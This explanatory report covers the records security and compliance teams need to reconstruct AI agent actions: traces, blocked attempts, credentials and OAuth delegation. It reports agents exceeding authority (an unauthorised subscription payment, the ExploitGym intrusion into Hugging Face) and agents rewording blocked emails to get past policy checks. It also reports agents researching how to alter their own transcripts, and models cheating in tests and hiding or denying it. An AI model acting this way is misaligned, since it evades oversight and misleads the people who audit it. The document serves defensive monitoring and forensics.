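# What evidence security teams need about AI agent activity: attempted actions, credentials and responsibility

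## What security and compliance teams ask about an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a mail service. A language model on its own only produces text, but with these tools it can act on files, accounts and services over many steps. When an agent does something unexpected inside a company's systems, security and compliance staff have to work out what happened from whatever records the software kept. Those records often lack the facts the staff need.

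### How an agent differs from other software

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". An agent receives instructions, uses them to fetch more information from other sources, processes the results, may take action, and returns a response. It can repeat this loop many times for a single request. A chatbot may also use tools, but according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) it uses them mainly to fulfil specific requests, while an agent decides for itself how to reach a goal.

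That freedom makes agents useful, but it also causes trouble for investigators. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, gives the example of an agent that is processing invoices when a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone. Conventional software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription would help it process the invoices, and try to pay for it. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, so every technical check could pass although nobody authorised the firm to enter a contract.

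### From a request to a changed system

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a small case involving an email. Zhao and colleagues constructed the case and its records for teaching, without running an agent.

A firm has a document agent that may read one matter folder (the files on a single case or piece of business), summarise it, and email documents. On 6 March 2026 the agent sends an email with an attachment to press@example.net, an address outside the firm. It is acting for an employee whose account is user:alvarez. Under the firm's policy P-7, the agent may email an attachment to an outsider only if a person has already approved a grant that covers the email. A grant is a permission issued by an authorization server, with a stated scope and lifetime. Every external email must also pass through the firm's mail gateway.

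An agent of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The employee types a request.
2. The harness adds the agent's standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends everything to the model. The harness is the software around the model that passes it context, carries out its tool calls and can record both.
3. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as opening a file in the matter folder. The harness opens the file and passes the contents back to the model. This step may repeat many times.
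4. The model produces another tool call, this time for the email tool, with the recipient and the attachment as its arguments.
5. The harness applies whatever rules the firm has set, which may include stopping to ask a person. It then passes the call to the mail service, together with a credential.
6. The gateway delivers the email. The harness hands the result to the model, which tells the employee that the job is done.

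The model never accesses the mail system directly, and in a careful set-up it never receives the credential. The employee's request only partly determines the email, because a file that the agent opened in step 3 can influence the call in step 4 as directly as the request does. OpenAI's guide warns security teams to treat such material as untrusted.

The steps can also run on machines that belong to different organisations. A harness may run on the employee's laptop, a company server or the model provider's systems. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and outside services. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public directory listed more than 16,800 MCP servers by 2025. Third parties or volunteers run many of the servers that companies connect to. An investigator may therefore have to ask several parties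 for records of one action.

Some basic terms for those records, and for the work that relies on them:

- A **log** is a record that software writes of events as they occur. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists its purposes as monitoring, auditing and forensics.
- A **trace** is the ordered record of one agent run: instructions, tool calls, approvals, refusals, results and sometimes the model's written reasoning.
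- A **credential** is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission.
- **Incident response** is the work of stopping a harmful event, containing it, repairing the damage and learning from it. OpenAI's guide counts as an agent incident any failure or misuse that creates an unauthorized effect, or plausibly could.

### The three questions

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a similar email. An agent reads customer records, then drafts and sends a message on behalf of a member of staff. The next day the recipient reports that the message disclosed information it should not have. Nian and colleagues want an auditor to be able to establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They argue that nobody can do this with confidence in most deployed systems.

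Investigators need to know what the agent attempted, which credentials it used, and who was responsible. They need all three answers to judge whether the agent kept to policy. To apply P-7 to the March email, for example, a reviewer must know that the agent sent it, which grant (if any) covered it, and which person approved that grant.

Security and compliance teams ask **what the agent attempted**, because a record of completed actions leaves out the attempts that were blocked. Nian and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a policy check blocks their agent's first email, and the agent then changes the content and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the record holds only the email that was sent, a reviewer cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or a way around the block. Conversely, a responder who sees an alarming tool call with no record of its result may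 mistake a blocked attempt for a breach.

**Which credentials were used.** A credential gives access to a system but does not establish that anyone wanted the particular action, as the lapsed subscription shows. Investigators still need to know which credential the agent used to determine what else it could have reached and what they must now revoke. They should also be able to identify whose account was in use, but this is difficult at many companies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 43% said that their agents rely on shared service accounts and 31% said that agents operate under human users' identities.

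The same survey found that 68% of respondents could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes them as unable to tell the two apart "very clearly", so some may be able to do it fairly well. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questionnaire. The figures for shared and borrowed accounts are probably more reliable, since they concern set-ups that respondents know about rather than how confident they feel.

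**Who was responsible?** According to OpenAI's guide, whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. That does little to identify who is responsible inside a company, where the employee who made the request, the manager who approved it, the team that configured the agent and the supplier of a tool may all have had a part. Booth and colleagues want the planned NIST project to link each action to the agent that took it, and each agent to a specific user. They also ask the public how to bind an agent's actions to a person's authorization, but do not answer the question themselves.

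In May 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released guidance on AI agents that lists accountability gaps among the new risks (CISA, 2026). ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes the warning that governance designed for human actors does "not always translate effectively" to agents.

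### Why ordinary logs are not enough

Companies already keep logs from operating systems, mail servers and cloud services, and many also run endpoint detection software, which watches laptops and servers for suspicious activity. The difficulty is that log entries can leave out who asked for an action. *AgentSpy* (2026), a tool for observing agents, works from the calls that programs make to the operating system. Each entry gives the process that made the call, the call itself, the resource involved and the result. An entry like this has no field for the request that started the process or for who made that request.

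Li and colleagues, whose ADR system monitors agents at the ride-hailing company Uber, explain that endpoint software records an agent writing a file but not the prompt, reasoning or tool call behind it. Saving a configuration file can therefore look the same as saving stolen passwords. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to summarise a support ticket, and the agent reads the machine's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) and makes a web request. A developer might have good reason to do both, so these actions are alarming only when compared with the user's request, "summarize this Jira ticket", which the endpoint log does not contain.

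The account name in a log can correctly identify the account used without showing who acted. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity for agents, describes the common practice of running an agent on an employee's computer with the employee's access. The agent can then impersonate the employee. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove that a particular party took an action so that the party cannot credibly deny it. If a firm's document agent used an employee's mailbox in this way, the mail log could contain the same sender, recipient and time whether the agent or the employee sent the email.

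Records kept by the agent's own software, covered in the next section, can supply some of what is missing. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, describes exporting users' prompts, approval decisions and tool results from its coding agent, Codex, because defenders cannot tell from traditional logs why the agent acted. But *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, finds that while agent logs commonly retain inputs, outputs and the circumstances of a run, fewer approaches capture the agent's reasons or the permissions that governed its actions. When those are not recorded, analysts can only infer them afterwards.

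Security teams still need traditional security logging, which OpenAI's own guide calls essential. A mail gateway's log entry gives little detail, but it comes from a system the agent does not control.

### Two readers of the same evidence

Security staff and compliance staff may open the same trace with different decisions to make.

A security analyst usually has minutes or hours to decide whether to stop an agent's activity. At OpenAI, endpoint software raises an alert when Codex does something unusual. A second AI agent then reviews the Codex logs, including the original request, the approvals, the tool results and any network blocks, and sends its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the activity is expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. At Uber, ADR covers more than 7,200 machines and over 10,000 agent sessions a day, too many for people to read, so a quick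 automated check picks out the sessions that deserve a closer look. ADR's sensor collects records once an hour, which suits reconstructing events afterwards. Uber added separate checks that run while the agent is working to block credential leaks as they occur.

When nobody recognises an AI agent's activity for what it is, the security team loses time to respond. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* (Goli, 2026) contrasts two cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems and contained the incident within an hour. In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a government portal on 18 June 2026, but Services Australia, the agency concerned, received no notice until 10 September, twelve weeks later. The comparison is rough because the institute was watching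 its own experiment, while Services Australia had no reason to expect an agent.

An analyst can act on partial evidence, because suspending an agent for an afternoon on a mistaken suspicion is an inconvenience, and the firm can switch the agent back on.

Compliance staff have more time but less room for guesswork, because they must show whether a rule was kept, perhaps months later and perhaps to an auditor or customer who does not take the firm's word for it. Goli points out that a policy of minimal access does not prove that an agent had minimal access when an incident occurred. The reviewer needs the version of the rule and the permissions in force at the time, and records that the firm has kept long enough and can still read. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), commissioned by Strata Identity, which also sells identity software, 84% of organisations doubted that they could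 pass a compliance audit of agent behaviour or access controls.

The two groups also need different amounts of content. An analyst trying to understand an agent's purpose will often want the prompt and the documents the agent read. A compliance reviewer may be able to apply P-7 with the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, the approval and the times, without reading the attachment.

In the email case, an analyst on 6 March would want to know whether the agent was still sending documents to press@example.net, and how to stop it. In April, a compliance officer reviewing March would have to account for every external email the agent had sent with an attachment that month, including those nobody had complained about.

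## Recording what the agent attempted

The harness usually has the fullest record of an agent run, because every message to the model and every tool call passes through it. How much an investigator can learn from it depends on which events the harness logs and on a few easily overlooked settings.

### The events in a useful trace

For the email that the document agent sent to press@example.net on 6 March, a useful trace would contain:

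- The request, in the employee's own words, with the account, the time and an identifier for the session.
- The context supplied to the model: its standing instructions, the list of tools, and the files it opened (or at least their names and fingerprints).
- The tool call with its full arguments, which here means the recipient, the text and the attachment.
- The policy decision, with the rules that applied and the version of the policy in force.
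- The approval or refusal, who gave it, and what that person could see at the time.
- Any retry, linked to the attempt it replaced.
- The result that the tool returned to the model, including errors.
- The side effect, meaning the change outside the agent. Here it is an email in somebody's inbox.

The result and the side effect can differ. A mail service may accept a message that later bounces, so the trace contains a successful result for an email nobody received.

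Context is often the weakest part of the record. Nian and colleagues observe that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer which file led to which call. Long tasks make this harder. Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) introduces a viewer for sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and warns that the record of one task can be spread across many files once the task involves child agents and context compactions. In a compaction, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary to save space. The model then works from the summary, so the trace should keep it alongside the original text.

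Records of policy decisions need more detail than "allowed" or "denied". *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes Oathpost, a system that checks each proposed tool call against a firm's rules and returns a decision to allow it, deny it or require approval. For each decision, it records the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an operation id that lets a reviewer match the request with its record.

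Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, describes an observe mode for trying out new rules in Oathpost, which Shaw built. In this mode, Oathpost records its decisions but lets every action go ahead, so a "deny" in the log does not mean that the action was blocked. Oathpost can also require changes to a call's arguments, such as removing an access key before the call goes out. The trace should therefore include the mode, the call that the model proposed and the call that ran.

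### Blocked and failed attempts

When an agent sends an email after an earlier version was refused, the reviewer has to compare the two versions, which isn't necessary for an identical email sent on the first attempt. The agent may have removed the confidential paragraph that triggered the rule, as the firm would want, or it may have reworded the paragraph so that the rule no longer matched. The reviewer can tell which happened only if the trace has the full text of both attempts. It also matters whether the person who approved the second version knew about the first.

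Denying an agent's action can influence what it does next. *AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a research prototype that allows or denies the system calls and network requests of coding agents. When the prototype denies one, the agent's harness adds an explanation to the tool's output, which the model reads before choosing its next step. If the trace leaves out the denial, that next step appears to have no cause.

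A permission error is fairly good evidence that the agent's credential did not allow the action. A timeout while sending an email is more ambiguous, because the mail service may or may not have sent the message. If the agent tries again, the recipient may get two copies, and the trace should contain two calls.

### Four places to collect records

| Collection point | What it sees | What it misses |
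|---|---|---|
| Harness | Request, context, tool calls, approvals, refusals and retries | What a command did once it started; actions outside the tools it monitors |
| Tool gateway or network proxy | Calls that pass through it, including those it blocks | The user's request; work on local files; traffic that takes another route |
| Endpoint | Processes, file changes and connections on one machine | The prompt and the approval; tools that run elsewhere |
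| Receiving service | What arrived, under which account, and what changed | Attempts that failed earlier; the reason for the action |

A firm can add its own recording at several points within the first two rows, and Shaw describes how they differ. A wrapper around each tool inside the agent's program receives every argument but no network destination. A hook, a check that a coding agent runs before each tool call, receives only the tool name and input that the agent reports. A gateway in front of an MCP server receives the tool name and arguments, but takes the client's identity from its own configuration. A network proxy can record a request's destination and the top-level fields of its contents.

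Shaw sent synthetic requests through all four to measure the differences. Of 1,540 cases that Oathpost's rules could evaluate, the proxy could not carry the information needed for 367, the hook for 1,188 and the MCP gateway for 1,195. Shaw attributes most of the gap at the hook and the gateway to how the test software was set up, so a firm that configures its software well should do better.

More worryingly, records can lose information without anyone noticing. Shaw deliberately made some collection points drop an argument before passing on the call. In 97 of 217 such cases, the decision did not change, and only comparing the recorded requests revealed the loss. A firm that tests only whether its controls block the right calls could miss this kind of fault.

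A gateway can record servers' responses as well as the agent's requests. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a gateway that logs every tool call and inspects each server's response before the agent receives it.

Endpoint records become much more useful when an analyst can join them to the harness's log. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi explains how the security team at Elastic, a search and security software company, does this by matching times and machine names. The harness's log records the command and the prompt that came before it. The endpoint log records the processes the command started, the files it wrote and the connections it opened. Matching by time is probably less reliable when several agents run on one machine. *AgentBouncer* uses a more exact method: the harness signals the start and end of each tool call, and the software links any system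 call in between to that tool.

The receiving service can confirm the side effect. In the March case, the mail gateway could show that one email left the firm at a certain time, but a first version that the harness had blocked would never have reached the gateway.

### What Codex and Claude Code export

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use similar event types, and both can send their logs to a central store through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting records from software. The Codex event names below come from Vaughan's independent guide, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, and the Claude Code names come from Niemi.

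| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | `codex.user_prompt` | `user_prompt` |
| Decision on a tool call | `codex.tool_decision` | `tool_decision` |
| Result of a tool call | `codex.tool_result` | `tool_result` |
| Request to the model | `codex.api_request` | `api_request` |
| Failed request to the model | Included in `codex.api_request` | `api_error` |
| Setting that keeps prompts | `log_user_prompt = true` | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS=1` |

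At the start of each session, Codex also emits an event that records its approval policy and sandbox mode (the limits on what it may access). According to OpenAI, the export also covers MCP server use and the network proxy's decisions to allow or deny connections, so it records blocked connections too.

Neither Codex nor Claude Code exports anything until an administrator or user turns the export on. Even then, both omit prompt text by default. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists `log_user_prompt = false` as the default, and Vaughan says that Codex then records only the prompt's length. Claude Code also omits tool arguments unless the firm sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`. A firm that turns on the export and changes nothing else will therefore learn that Claude Code used a tool successfully at 10:40, but not what the user asked for or what the tool did.

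The configuration OpenAI published for its own use of Codex records prompts. Elastic's configuration records both prompts and tool arguments, and Elastic distributes it as a managed setting that users cannot override. Firms that do the same will collect personal and confidential text, which a later section on redaction covers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, includes prompts and tool details automatically once an administrator sets up the export. This feature is available only on Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork.

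The decision events deserve a careful reading. Claude Code distinguishes six sources of a decision:

- `config`: a setting or policy allowed the call automatically
- `hook`: a script decided
- `user_temporary`: the user accepted this one call
- `user_permanent`: the user clicked "always allow" for this tool
- `user_reject`: the user refused the call
- `user_abort`: the user ended the session

A reviewer applying P-7 should not treat `user_permanent` as approval of the March email, because the employee may have clicked "always allow" weeks earlier with no particular message in mind.

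Codex has a similar problem. Vaughan lists only two sources for its decisions, configuration and user. But OpenAI also runs Codex with Auto-review, a feature that lets a second AI agent approve certain requests without asking a person. Firms that use Auto-review should check how those approvals appear in their logs before they assume "approved" means that a person agreed.

There are other gaps in what these exports capture:

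- As Niemi describes it, Claude Code's result event gives the tool's name, whether it succeeded and how long it took. The text that came back to the model is not on the list, so an instruction hidden in a file could influence the agent without appearing in the exported log.
- Cowork runs in a sandbox, and if the firm has not allowed the sandbox to reach the log collector, the export fails silently.
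- As of version 0.125.0, according to Vaughan, Codex exported nothing when it ran as an MCP server for another agent.
- Activity on Anthropic's website appears only in a separate compliance log.

Vaughan recommends keeping every tool decision but only a 10% sample of routine telemetry. That is reasonable for monitoring costs and performance, but a compliance officer who must account for every external email sent in March needs more than one session in ten. Vaughan also suggests that a firm can use the decision events to prove that no shell command ran unless a rule or a person approved it. That proof would require every session to export all its decisions, which the MCP gap alone prevents.

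Both agents also keep files on the machine where they run, and these are often more complete than the export. *Lab Notes* (2026), a forensic examiner's blog post, reports that Claude Code by default writes a transcript of each session with the exact commands, their full output, the time and the working directory. For Codex, the security firm Intrinsec describes a history file that holds only the user's prompts and a separate session file with the full history. An investigator who collects only the history file will miss the agent's actions. Under the default settings, the best record of an agent's work may be on an employee's laptop, in files that the agent might be able to change.

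### Measuring what a log captured

Nian and colleagues define several measures of how much a log captured. Two of them, action coverage rate and record fidelity, apply to policy-relevant actions, which include tool calls, file operations, external requests and approvals.

**Action coverage rate** is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all policy-relevant actions

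**Record fidelity** is a measure of how complete the entries are. For each recorded action, the reviewer divides the number of necessary fields that survive by the number needed to reconstruct the action's effect, and then averages the results:

average of (surviving necessary fields ÷ necessary fields), over recorded actions only

**Lifecycle phase coverage** deals with the stages of a run. A phase is an unbroken series of steps of the same kind, and it counts as observed if the record is enough to establish that it happened and what kind it was:

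observed phases ÷ all phases

A hypothetical agent run has six policy-relevant actions, and the record of each needs four fields: the kind of event, its time, its content and its outcome. Log A records only completed tool calls, while Log B also records blocks and approvals. Neither log includes content, but the firm's mail gateway keeps a copy of the sent email, which supplies the content for the last action.

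| Action | Phase | Fields in log A | Fields in log B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads first file | Gathering | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Agent reads second file | Gathering | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Agent reads third file | Gathering | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Agent tries to send email; policy check blocks it | First attempt | None | 3 of 4 |
| Employee approves a revised email | Approval | None | 3 of 4 |
| Agent sends the revised email | Sending | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

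For log A:

- Action coverage rate: 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67
- Record fidelity: (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.81
- Lifecycle phase coverage: 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50

For log B:

- Action coverage rate: 6 ÷ 6 = 1
- Record fidelity: (5 × 0.75 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.79
- Lifecycle phase coverage: 4 ÷ 4 = 1

A reader of log A would think the agent read three files and sent an email without incident. Log B is plainly better, but its record fidelity is slightly lower because the average includes two more incomplete entries. Any report that quotes record fidelity should also give the coverage rate.

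Log B still lacks the text of the blocked email, so a reviewer cannot tell what the agent changed. It also lacks the content of the approval, so the log doesn't show that the employee approved this particular message. Unless another record shows this, compliance with P-7 is undecidable, meaning that the surviving records can neither support nor contradict it. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, no number of other entries will settle whether the agent complied.

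These measures are easy to calculate for an invented run because its author knows everything that happened. In a real incident, nobody has the full list of actions to divide by. A firm can address this by scripting test runs or by comparing the agent's log with an independent record. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that lifecycle phase coverage cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one the software failed to record, and suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed. They do not say what score is good enough.

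### The Aegis test

Recording a call before it runs means pausing the agent, which may slow its work. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) tested software that modifies the libraries an agent uses to communicate with its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, Aegis suspends the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate service. The service searches the arguments for 22 suspicious patterns and applies the firm's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes the decision to a signed log.

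Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set. It also raised 6 false alarms on 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all for database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled a known attack.

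The delay is tiny compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that Yuan and colleagues give for a typical model response. Other systems add longer but still tolerable delays. Shaw measured median delays between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds for Oathpost, depending on the collection point. Microsoft reports less than a millisecond, but that figure covers only policy evaluation.

The false alarms could be a bigger burden. Uber runs over 10,000 agent sessions a day, so a 1.2% rate would produce about 120 false alarms daily even if each session made only one tool call, and real sessions usually make many. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools, which would probably remove most of the false alarms they saw.

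Yuan and colleagues ran the test on a local installation, so it does not measure the delay across a company's network. The timing also excludes the wait for a human reviewer, which can last up to five minutes. The 48 attacks were of known types, so the test does not show how well Aegis handles new ones. Aegis does not record calls that an agent makes outside the modified libraries.

Yuan and colleagues did not measure how complete the resulting records were, which is the largest omission for investigators. Nian and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the Aegis paper, cite the test as evidence that good records are practical, but concede that they have not fully audited any deployed system. The test still makes it hard to argue that recording tool calls in advance is too burdensome for firms.

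### Session files from a compromised server

An incident in 2026 gave investigators an unusually full set of session files. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the security research group OALABS (also known as OpenAnalysis), describes a server that an attacker had taken over and used to run Claude Code and Codex. The server's owner copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine and gave the copy to the researchers.

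The directory held more than 1,000 agent sessions, with the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and any policy violations. There were too many to read by hand, so OALABS had Claude write a program to sort and search them. The sessions and the other files in the directory documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

The files also recorded work by two different users. File timestamps indicated that the copy of Claude had been in use for months before the server was compromised, and the earliest sessions concerned website design. By putting the sessions in chronological order, OALABS found that the installation had first belonged to a software developer. An attacker broke into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole installation on 16 February. An investigator who assumed that the installation had only one user would have attributed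 the attacker's work to the developer, or the developer's work to the attacker.

The records also included refusals. OALABS counted nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex, and the prompts showed the attacker rephrasing a request after a refusal. That count probably understates how often the agents refused. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, a secondary account, says that Codex turned down several direct requests. If so, some refusals must have appeared as ordinary replies rather than policy violation events, and searching only for those events would miss them.

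Nothing in the session logs confirmed whether the attacker made any money, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Claude had written reports estimating what the stolen data was worth, but those are evidence of what the attacker wanted to know. A sale would have happened outside the agent, so investigators would need other records to find it.

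The researchers had these files because the attacker was careless and the owner copied the directory before wiping the server. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes a similar find, a large collection of prompt logs that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini left on machines. More careful attackers are presumably underrepresented in both cases. The lesson for response teams is to copy an agent's directories before cleaning a machine.

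### Written reasoning as evidence of purpose

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators turn to it to find out why an agent did something. Central logs often omit it. The five Claude Code event types that Niemi lists do not include it, and Vaughan's list for Codex includes a count of reasoning tokens (small units of text) but not the reasoning itself. Investigators are more likely to find it in session files, as OALABS did, or to need to request it from the model's provider.

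A record of what the agents attempted was central to one investigation in 2026. In July, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI to form an independent view of what the agents had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The version of their report from METR (2026), the research organisation that employs Wijk and Cotra, concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, more than by stealing the answers. The word "seemed" is appropriate because either purpose could have led to much the same network traffic. The investigators therefore needed more than a record of connections.

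The same report finds that agents researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had solved the task. Written reasoning is useful for finding mistaken beliefs like this, which are hard to detect from actions alone. But the finding also gives investigators a reason to check that a transcript is genuine before drawing conclusions from its reasoning.

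An agent's written reasoning can also omit the actions an investigator most needs to know about. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face ExploitGym Incident*, by cyberwarrior76, summarises tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which five models each attempted 475 runs. All five cheated, at rates of 7.8% to 14.1%, for example by searching the internet for solutions or getting around network restrictions. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. An investigator therefore cannot clear an agent on the basis of innocent-looking reasoning or a later denial.

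An agent's reasoning may also repeat something false that a user told it. The attacker in the OALABS case presented the work as authorised security testing. An agent that accepted this might describe its own actions as authorised. That description would be evidence of what the attacker had claimed, but not of real permission.

Written reasoning is most useful when it contains a claim that investigators can check. Yuan and colleagues propose comparing a model's reasoning with its actual tool calls automatically, but leave this to future work. A person can already do it for a single case. Suppose the document agent's reasoning on 6 March cited a note in the matter folder with an instruction to send all statements to press@example.net. The investigator could look for the note in the folder. If it is there, and the trace shows that the agent opened it before sending the email, the explanation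 is fairly strong. If there is no such note, and no sign that anyone deleted one, the investigator still does not know why the agent chose that address.

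## Establishing which credentials were used

An investigator may never learn why the document agent chose press@example.net, but should be able to find out whose authority it used to send the email. The mail gateway accepts a request because it comes with a valid credential. How much the gateway can record about that credential depends on how the firm set up the agent to sign in.

### Four ways for an agent to sign in

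The firm could have given the document agent access to email in any of these ways:

- **Borrowed session:** the agent works through the mailbox or browser session that the employee, Alvarez, has already signed in to.
- **Shared service account:** several agents, and perhaps some scripts and administrators, use one account.
- **Own identity:** the document agent has an account or certificate that nothing else uses.
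- **Delegated token:** the agent presents a token that names both Alvarez and the agent.

| Arrangement | What the mail log can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed session | Alvarez's account | Whether Alvarez or the agent sent the email |
| Shared service account | The account's name | Which agent sent the email, or for whom |
| Own identity | The agent | Who asked for the email |
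| Delegated token | Alvarez, the agent and the token's identifier | Whether Alvarez wanted this particular email |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for swapping one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When an agent impersonates a user, the receiving system cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity while it represents the user. An agent that borrows a user's session is in effect impersonating that user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends replacing impersonation with explicit delegation.

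A separate identity suits an agent that doesn't act for a particular person, such as one that checks invoices every night. If the agent uses that identity for an employee's request, the investigator has to find out who the employee was from the harness's trace. Some agents do both kinds of work, so a firm may need both an agent identity and delegated tokens, and its logs should show which one the agent used.

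A delegated token gives the most information, but only if the service writes it down. Many services don't.

### How OAuth delegation works

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without handing over the password. For the document agent, it would work like this:

1. **Consent.** The agent's software opens the firm's authorization server in Alvarez's browser. Alvarez signs in, sees which permissions the agent wants, and approves them.
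2. **Grant.** The server records the permission and sends a short-lived code back to the agent's software.
3. **First token.** The software hands in the code and proves its own identity with a separate credential. In return it gets an access token. The server now has a record of who consented and which software collected the token, and the agent has never handled Alvarez's password.
4. **Exchange.** The agent asks the server for a token that works at the mail gateway. It submits the first token to identify Alvarez (the subject token) and one of its own to identify itself (the actor token). The server checks both and issues a new token.
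5. **Check.** The gateway verifies the new token's signature, or asks the server whether the token is valid. It also checks that the token has not expired, that it is for the mail gateway, and that its scope covers sending email. It then accepts or refuses the request.

A token exchange can easily omit the agent's name. According to Jones and colleagues, a request that contains only a subject token results in impersonation. Even when the agent submits both a subject token and an actor token, the authorization server's configuration determines whether the new token names both parties.

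*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a company gateway that uses this exchange. According to the paper, the most common configuration mistake is setting the server to look for the gateway's name in the first token. The server would then reject valid requests, because that token is for the agent's own application and contains the application's name instead.

A firm can check its own set-up by decoding a token from a test run and looking for the agent's name.

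### What a decoded token contains

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed pieces of text. Anyone who holds a JWT can usually decode it and read its fields.

The email to press@example.net makes a poor example, because no grant in the authorization server's log covers it. An email that the same agent sent two days earlier is better documented. In the records that Zhao and colleagues constructed, the server logged Alvarez's approval of grant g-5531 at 10:02:11 on 4 March, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. A decoded token for that email might look like this:

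```json
{
  "iss": "https://as.example-firm.com",
  "sub": "user:alvarez",
  "act": { "sub": "agent:doc-agent" },
  "client_id": "document-platform",
  "aud": "https://mail.example-firm.com",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "iat": 1772618532,
  "exp": 1772618832,
  "jti": "tok-7c1e",
  "grant_id": "g-5531"
}
```

| Field | Meaning | Should the mail gateway log it? |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer: the authorization server | Yes, since two servers could use the same names |
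| `sub` | Subject: the person whose authority the agent is using | Yes |
| `act` | Actor: the agent using that authority | Yes, with any earlier actors listed inside it |
| `client_id` | Client: the registered application that requested the token | Yes |
| `aud` | Audience: the service that should accept the token | Only if the token was for another service |
| `scope` | What the token permits | Yes |
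| `iat`, `exp` | Times of issue and expiry, in seconds since 1970 | Optional if the authorization server keeps them |
| `jti` | The token's unique identifier | Yes |
| `grant_id` | The grant behind the token (this firm's own addition) | Yes |

This token was valid for five minutes, from 10:02:12 to 10:07:12. Its scope allowed the agent to email anyone. The grant records the recipient and attachment that Alvarez approved, so a reviewer applying P-7 needs the grant as well as the token.

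In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) explains that many firms use the client to infer which agent acted. This fails when several agents run behind one registered application, as in this example. `document-platform` could be the client for a dozen agents, and only the actor field identifies `doc-agent` as the one that made the request. McGuinness's draft would standardise the actor field across several types of token.

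MCP's early approach to registration let any software register itself with a server and receive a client identifier. South points out that such an identifier may have no link to a real developer or organisation. If the same identifier appears in the client field of two log entries, an investigator can tell that both requests came from the same registration, but not who was behind it.

### Logging a fingerprint instead of the secret

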